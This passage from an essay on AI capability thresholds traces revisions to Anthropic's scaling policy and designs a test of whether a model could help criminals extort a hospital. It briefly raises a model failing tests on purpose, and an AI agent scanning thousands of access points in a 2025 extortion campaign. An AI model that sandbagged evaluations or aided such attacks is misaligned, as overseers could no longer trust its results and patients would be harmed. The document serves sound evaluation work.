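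Crossing the higher weapons threshold would also have required less of Anthropic under version 3.4 than it might have under version 2.2. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected the threshold to require ASL-4, a new and stronger set of safeguards that it had yet to define. Under version 3.4, it promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, "covering the most likely vectors", and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes.

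### What the thresholds fix, and what they leave open

| Version and danger | Actor | Route | Harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, self-copying | The model | Five placeholder tasks | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Half the tasks, each at least once in ten tries |
| 1.0, misuse | At first, attackers who don't work for a state | Open | As above | Open |
| 2.2, weapons made by novices | People with basic technical training, funding and up to a year | Open | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Open, but compared with the online resources of 2023 |
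| 2.2, faster AI research | Open | Open | Open | About 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
| 3.1, novel weapons | Threat actors, with one example | Open | Far beyond COVID-19 | Open |
| 3.4, novel weapons | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Replacing the specialist | COVID-19 or worse | Open, but compared with the AI models of 2023 |
| 3.4, faster AI research | Anthropic's models | Replacing all research staff, or speeding up progress | Open | Double two different rates of progress |

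After 2023, Anthropic no longer wrote a list of tasks and a pass mark into its policy as the test for a danger. However, its novel weapons threshold is more detailed in version 3.4 than in version 3.1, and some of the added detail concerns the attack route, where detail is most likely to make a scenario too narrow.

The revisions also changed which dangers the framework covered. Version 2.2 covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but the 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to keep assessing cyberattacks but set no threshold for them, and version 3.4 still has none. Yet in April 2026 the company restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability. That speaks well of its judgement, but anyone who relied on the thresholds to know what would hold up a release would have been wrong.

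### Learning or retreating

The developers' account fits some of these changes well. The five tasks were a poor guide to danger, and keeping them would have produced false alarms without providing any information about biology. Explaining what "double" means made the research threshold clearer, with no obvious benefit to the company. Version 2 also required the company to look for untested threat models, which made it more demanding than version 1 in the area where narrow scenarios do the most damage.

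The critics' account fits the changes in what companies promise to do once a threshold is reached. Anthropic first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but later limited that promise to certain conditions concerning its competitors. It explained the change by what it can achieve alone, and better tests would not have altered that explanation. Readers who look only at the definitions of dangerous capabilities will miss this change, because a company can define a danger more precisely while promising to do less about it.

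Three revisions are hard to judge because the threshold changed just as it was about to matter: those concerning insiders in May 2025, the entry-level researcher in February 2026, and novel weapons a few weeks before Mythos 5. Critics can reasonably find the timing suspicious. But people often discover a threshold's faults when they first try to apply it to a real model, so a company that was honestly learning would often revise at the same moment, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

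Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose revisions and also make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve revisions, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic could assign the wording of its thresholds to people who have no part in release decisions, much as the NRC came to keep industry comments away from its threat analysts.

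It could also apply both the old and the new wording to the next model and publish both results, as IIHS did when it ran its old and new side tests in parallel. This would take little extra work, because most of the evidence is the same. Doing so in June 2026 would have shown whether Mythos 5 fell short of both definitions of a novel weapon or only the newer one.

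## Choosing how specific to be: a worked example

Anthropic revised its thresholds one at a time, sometimes shortly before it had to apply them to a model. An evaluator who starts earlier can make the same choices in a sensible order. Suppose the risk is that a small criminal group uses an AI system to extort money from a regional hospital.

This is plausible. Jackson and colleagues report that the attacker in the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations demanded up to $500,000. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests looking for targets that are too unprofitable to interest skilled intruders today but would be worth attacking if AI made the work cheap. A regional hospital may well be such a target.

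### The same risk at three levels

| Version | Scenario | Test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too vague to fail | The model significantly helps criminals extort a hospital. | An expert questions the model and judges whether its help is significant. | Any help that this expert considers insignificant |
| Too narrow to trust | With the model's help, a group writes an English email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, then locks the patient records. | The model writes the email, and judges decide whether it would work. | Phone calls, other languages, software flaws, suppliers, and theft of the records |
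| Middle | Three people with ordinary IT skills, $20,000 and three months use the model to stop a hospital's clinical systems for a day, or to steal 10,000 patients' records, by any route. | The model attempts a random sample of attacks on practice hospitals, and a team of experts then looks for any way to cause the same harm. | Routes that neither the sample nor the experts find, more capable groups, and smaller harms |

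The figures in the middle version are only illustrations.

Two experts could easily disagree about the vague version, and a developer could always argue that the model's help was available online. Jackson and colleagues find the same weakness in the companies' cyber thresholds, which often depend on words such as "meaningful" and "material". They also object that many frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with people working without AI. Each new model may then look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the total increase is large. The middle version therefore needs a comparison with the same group working without AI.

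The narrow version gives a clear result, but a model that writes poor emails would pass even if it was excellent at finding software flaws.

Some published thresholds have similar faults. One of Meta's scenarios is an automated attack on a company with fully updated software and other defences that follow best practice. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues judged this unlikely for now and warned that focusing on such cases could divert attention from common attacks. A hospital with old software is a much easier target, so a model that couldn't carry out the attack in Meta's scenario could still help shut the hospital down.

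The AI company Magic came closer to the middle version. One of its thresholds describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing who has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies the actor, the resources and the harm but not the route, though people could still disagree about what counts as a substantial chance.

The middle version combines the four approaches. It fixes the adversary, as nuclear regulators do, and states the harm as a goal-based rule would. The evaluators list routes in order to create the sample, and they begin with the tests that are cheapest to run. They have six choices to make:

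1. Which details does the harm depend on?
2. Is any step common to all routes?
3. Which variants of the attack should stay secret?
4. How much open-ended testing is enough?
5. Which assumptions should the evaluators declare?
6. What event should force them to revise the scenario?

### Which details to keep

The scenario can leave out the email's language and the employee's job, because the group could change either and still extort the hospital. It has to include the group's skill and resources, because a state's hackers might succeed without any AI, while a complete beginner might fail even with it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends grouping cyber attackers into broad types, since nobody can predict what each individual will do. For example, it separates criminals from states and divides the criminals by sophistication and by whether they want a ransom or trade secrets.

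The evaluators also have to specify the hospital's defences, which are easy to forget. A hospital with good backups can restore locked records, but backups don't help if the group threatens to publish the records. The evaluators could build several practice hospitals, from badly maintained to well defended, and report the results for each.

They should also state who is using the model. Jackson and colleagues complain that companies often don't make clear whether a threshold describes the model alone or the model used by a novice or an expert. In the hospital test, someone with the group's level of skill would instruct the model.

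The Institute describes three ways a model can increase the harm from cyberattacks. It can let criminals carry out more attacks with the same resources, make each attack more likely to succeed, or allow more people to attempt one. A success rate doesn't measure the first, so the evaluators should also record how many hours of human work each attack takes.

### Looking for a step on every route

This scenario has no difficult step common to every route that the evaluators could usefully concentrate on. For example, the group can avoid the hospital's own network by stealing copies of the records from a supplier. Every route requires the group to send a demand and collect the money, but criminals already do this without AI.

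The Institute notes that a model's weak performance on one step can be strong evidence that it would do badly at the whole task. In the hospital example, that weakness is evidence about the group's chances only if the group can't avoid the step and can't do it without the model.

### What 20 failures show

Because no single step is decisive, the evaluators need to test many versions of the attack. They list families of routes, such as deceiving staff, exploiting software flaws and going through suppliers. They combine each family with different hospitals and kinds of harm to produce several hundred variants. They publish the families but keep the variants secret, so that a developer can't prepare for particular ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the American standards agency that houses the Institute's successor, has launched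 a programme to test models on data they have not seen, though it will initially cover models that interpret images.

Suppose the evaluators draw 20 variants at random and the model fails them all. Let *p* be the share of all the variants that the model could complete. The chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

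(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

If a model fails all *n* randomly chosen variants, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the share of variants it could complete, is about 3/*n*. This approximation works for small *p* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 20 failures the bound is 3/20, or 15%, meaning that a model able to complete more than 15% of the variants would fail 20 random ones less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 failures, and to 1% about 300.

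The calculation assumes that the model succeeds whenever a variant is within its ability. Suppose it succeeds in only 30% of tries at such variants. With one try at each, the 20 failures show only that 0.30 × *p* is below 13.9%, so *p* could be as high as 46%. With ten independent tries at each variant, the model would complete 97% of those within its ability, so if it still failed every try, the bound would fall to about 14%.

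The bound is also much weaker for each family of routes. With five variants from each of four families, the bound for any one family is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The model could be fairly good at deceiving staff, for instance, and still fail all five tests in that family. A bound of about 14% for every family would take 20 variants from each, or 80 in total.

### Why a random sample can mislead

Even a perfect random sample measures the wrong thing, because an attacker doesn't choose variants at random. If the model can complete 5% of the variants, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it will fail all 20 tests and the evaluators will report a reassuring result. A criminal who knows which variants work will use one of those, and will get as much help as if the model could complete them all.

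The criminal doesn't need to know in advance which variants work, because trying 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Trying 60 by hand is a lot of work, but the AI agent in the 2025 extortion campaign scanned thousands of remote-access points.

According to the blog Future Ethics, a NIST report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its "generalized accuracy", and says evaluations often confuse the two. The 15% bound is a generalized measure, since it covers all the variants the evaluators could have drawn. But a hospital's safety depends on the easiest variant, which may be very different from the average. The bound also doesn't cover any route missing from the original list.

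### Searching for the easy way in

The evaluators therefore also need a red team, experts who look for a way to cause the harm as an attacker would. The European code of practice already requires such open-ended testing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice on red teams is about testing safeguards, but most of it applies to the hospital too. The advice is to give the team a clear goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard, and to choose people who are able to succeed and are independent of the developer.

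The Institute also wants evaluators to compare the red team's expertise, time and resources with the attacker's and make up for any shortfall. If the red team has a month to imitate a group that has three, the evaluators could give it extra access to the model or let it start with part of the attack already done. A practice task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If the practice hospital has alert security staff day and night and most regional hospitals do not, the red team's failure proves little. A second team without AI should attempt the same task, to provide the comparison that the middle version needs.

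How much of this testing to do depends partly on price. Suppose each sampled variant costs $1,000 to build and run, and a red team costs $60,000 a month. The first 20 variants cost $20,000 and lower the bound to 15%. Another 40 cost $40,000 and lower it to 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 240 more, which cost $240,000, enough to pay for four months of red-teaming. Well before that point, the red team is probably a better use of the money, because it looks for the easy variants that a random sample may miss.

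A red team can't show that it has finished, so the evaluators should agree on a stopping rule beforehand. They might end the search once the team has gone two weeks without finding a new family of routes. If the team does find one, the evaluators add variants of it to the list for the next model.

### What to declare, and when to revise

After a reassuring result, the evaluators still have to say what it depends on. As in a safety case, they would have to declare that they had covered the routes such a group would find and had brought out the model's full ability. The hospital test also rests on these assumptions:

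- The practice hospitals are at least as easy to attack as real ones.
- The model did not fail on purpose.
- The group has no better tools for directing the model than the evaluators had.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require such a list, with a justification for each assumption and a review by outside experts. The developer would publish the list unless doing so would alert attackers to new methods. They propose that regulators halt development if the list is missing or the justifications are inadequate. That seems too severe for a scenario about one hospital, although it may suit the catastrophic risks they have in mind. For the hospital, it would be enough to apply their milder rule, which would let the developer claim only that the model had failed the particular tests.

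The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks for less. Its draft guidelines would have developers record how they chose their threat profiles (its term for threat models) and why they judged the coverage "adequate". Developers decide what is adequate, much as they decide what is "appropriate" under the European code. This draft is the second and was open for comment until March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

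The Institute also asks developers to plan how they will update the list of threat profiles as new kinds of misuse appear. A plan is easier to enforce if it names the events that require a revision. For the hospital, these could be:

- a real attack that succeeds by a route outside the listed families
- a new tool that lets the same model do much more
- a model that completes most of the variants
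- the passing of a year without any of these.

Evaluators can also check their predictions against real attacks. The Institute suggests comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened after similar models came into use. It also recommends a margin of safety between the measured risk and the level a developer will accept, partly because attackers keep learning after a model's release. For example, if evaluators consider it unacceptable for the model to complete 15% of the variants, they might require stronger safeguards at 5%.

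Other official guidance gives little help with these choices. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results, and how evaluators should build their own tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

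### A probability in place of a pass mark

Jackson and colleagues object to thresholds that treat a model as safe on one side of a line and dangerous on the other. They would rather estimate how likely various levels of harm are and update the estimates as evidence arrives.

A simple version for the hospital starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for *p*, the share of variants the model can complete. After *n* failures and no successes, the probability that *p* exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards if the probability that *p* exceeds 5% is 20% or higher.

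| Result | Probability that *p* exceeds 5% | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 failures | 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% | Yes |
| 40 failures | 0.95⁴¹ ≈ 12% | No |

A rule that requires the model to fail every test would treat these two results as equal. Under the probabilistic rule, the developer gets credit for testing more and can't benefit from stopping early. But the answer depends on the starting assumption about *p*, so that assumption belongs on the list of declared assumptions too. Someone who initially thought high values of *p* were unlikely would need fewer tests to reach the same conclusion.

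This calculation also can't include an easy route found by the red team, because the team didn't find it by random sampling. The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose can combine evidence such as test results, expert opinion and reports of real incidents. A network for the hospital might estimate the chance of a successful attack from the attackers' skill, the quality of the model's messages and the hospital's ability to detect an intrusion.

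Such a network can be precise but wrong. Data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, and security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. Someone has to review the network's structure regularly, as well as its numbers. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether it omits important variables and whether, given only earlier data, it would have predicted the 2025 campaigns. They also recognise that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, not statistics. Their own sample threshold still refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they admit it has some of the faults they criticise.

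Their most useful advice for a small evaluation team, which doesn't require a network, is to break a threshold into parts and link each part to several scenarios, so that no single scenario has to be perfect from the start. For instance, a test of whether a model can move through a network undetected is relevant to banks as well as hospitals.

### What the middle version costs

At the invented prices above, 20 variants and a month's work by two red teams, one with AI and one without, would cost $140,000. The narrow email test might cost a few hundred dollars. Later models would be somewhat cheaper to test, because the practice hospitals would already exist and the team without AI wouldn't have to repeat its work. Even so, a developer with dozens of scenarios couldn't afford the full test for all of them. It would have to reserve it for the most serious scenarios and for models that do well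 on cheaper tests.

The results are also harder to compare. Suppose one model completes six of its 20 variants and the next completes nine of a different 20. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 40% of the time. Giving both models the same variants reduces this problem but makes those variants harder to keep secret. An evaluator could reuse a fixed set of variants for comparison and draw new ones for the rest of the test. NIST's statistical method may also help, because it estimates how difficult each question is, so evaluators could adjust for an unusually hard draw.

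Keeping the variants secret also conflicts with what Jackson and colleagues want, which is for an evaluation's design, scoring and difficulty to be clear and ideally open to inspection. The evaluators could publish the scoring rules from the start and each variant when they retire it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then at least find faults in past tests.

The greatest drawback may be that evaluators gain more discretion, because they choose the group's budget, the families of routes, the practice hospitals' defences and when to stop searching. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer could assume that the criminals have only $5,000 and two weeks. Recording every choice before testing begins would make this harder, as would leaving the choices to people with no stake in the release.

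The evaluators should also report how the result changes under a similar assumption. If a group with $20,000 fails but one with $40,000 succeeds, readers need to know that the conclusion depends on the budget the evaluators picked.
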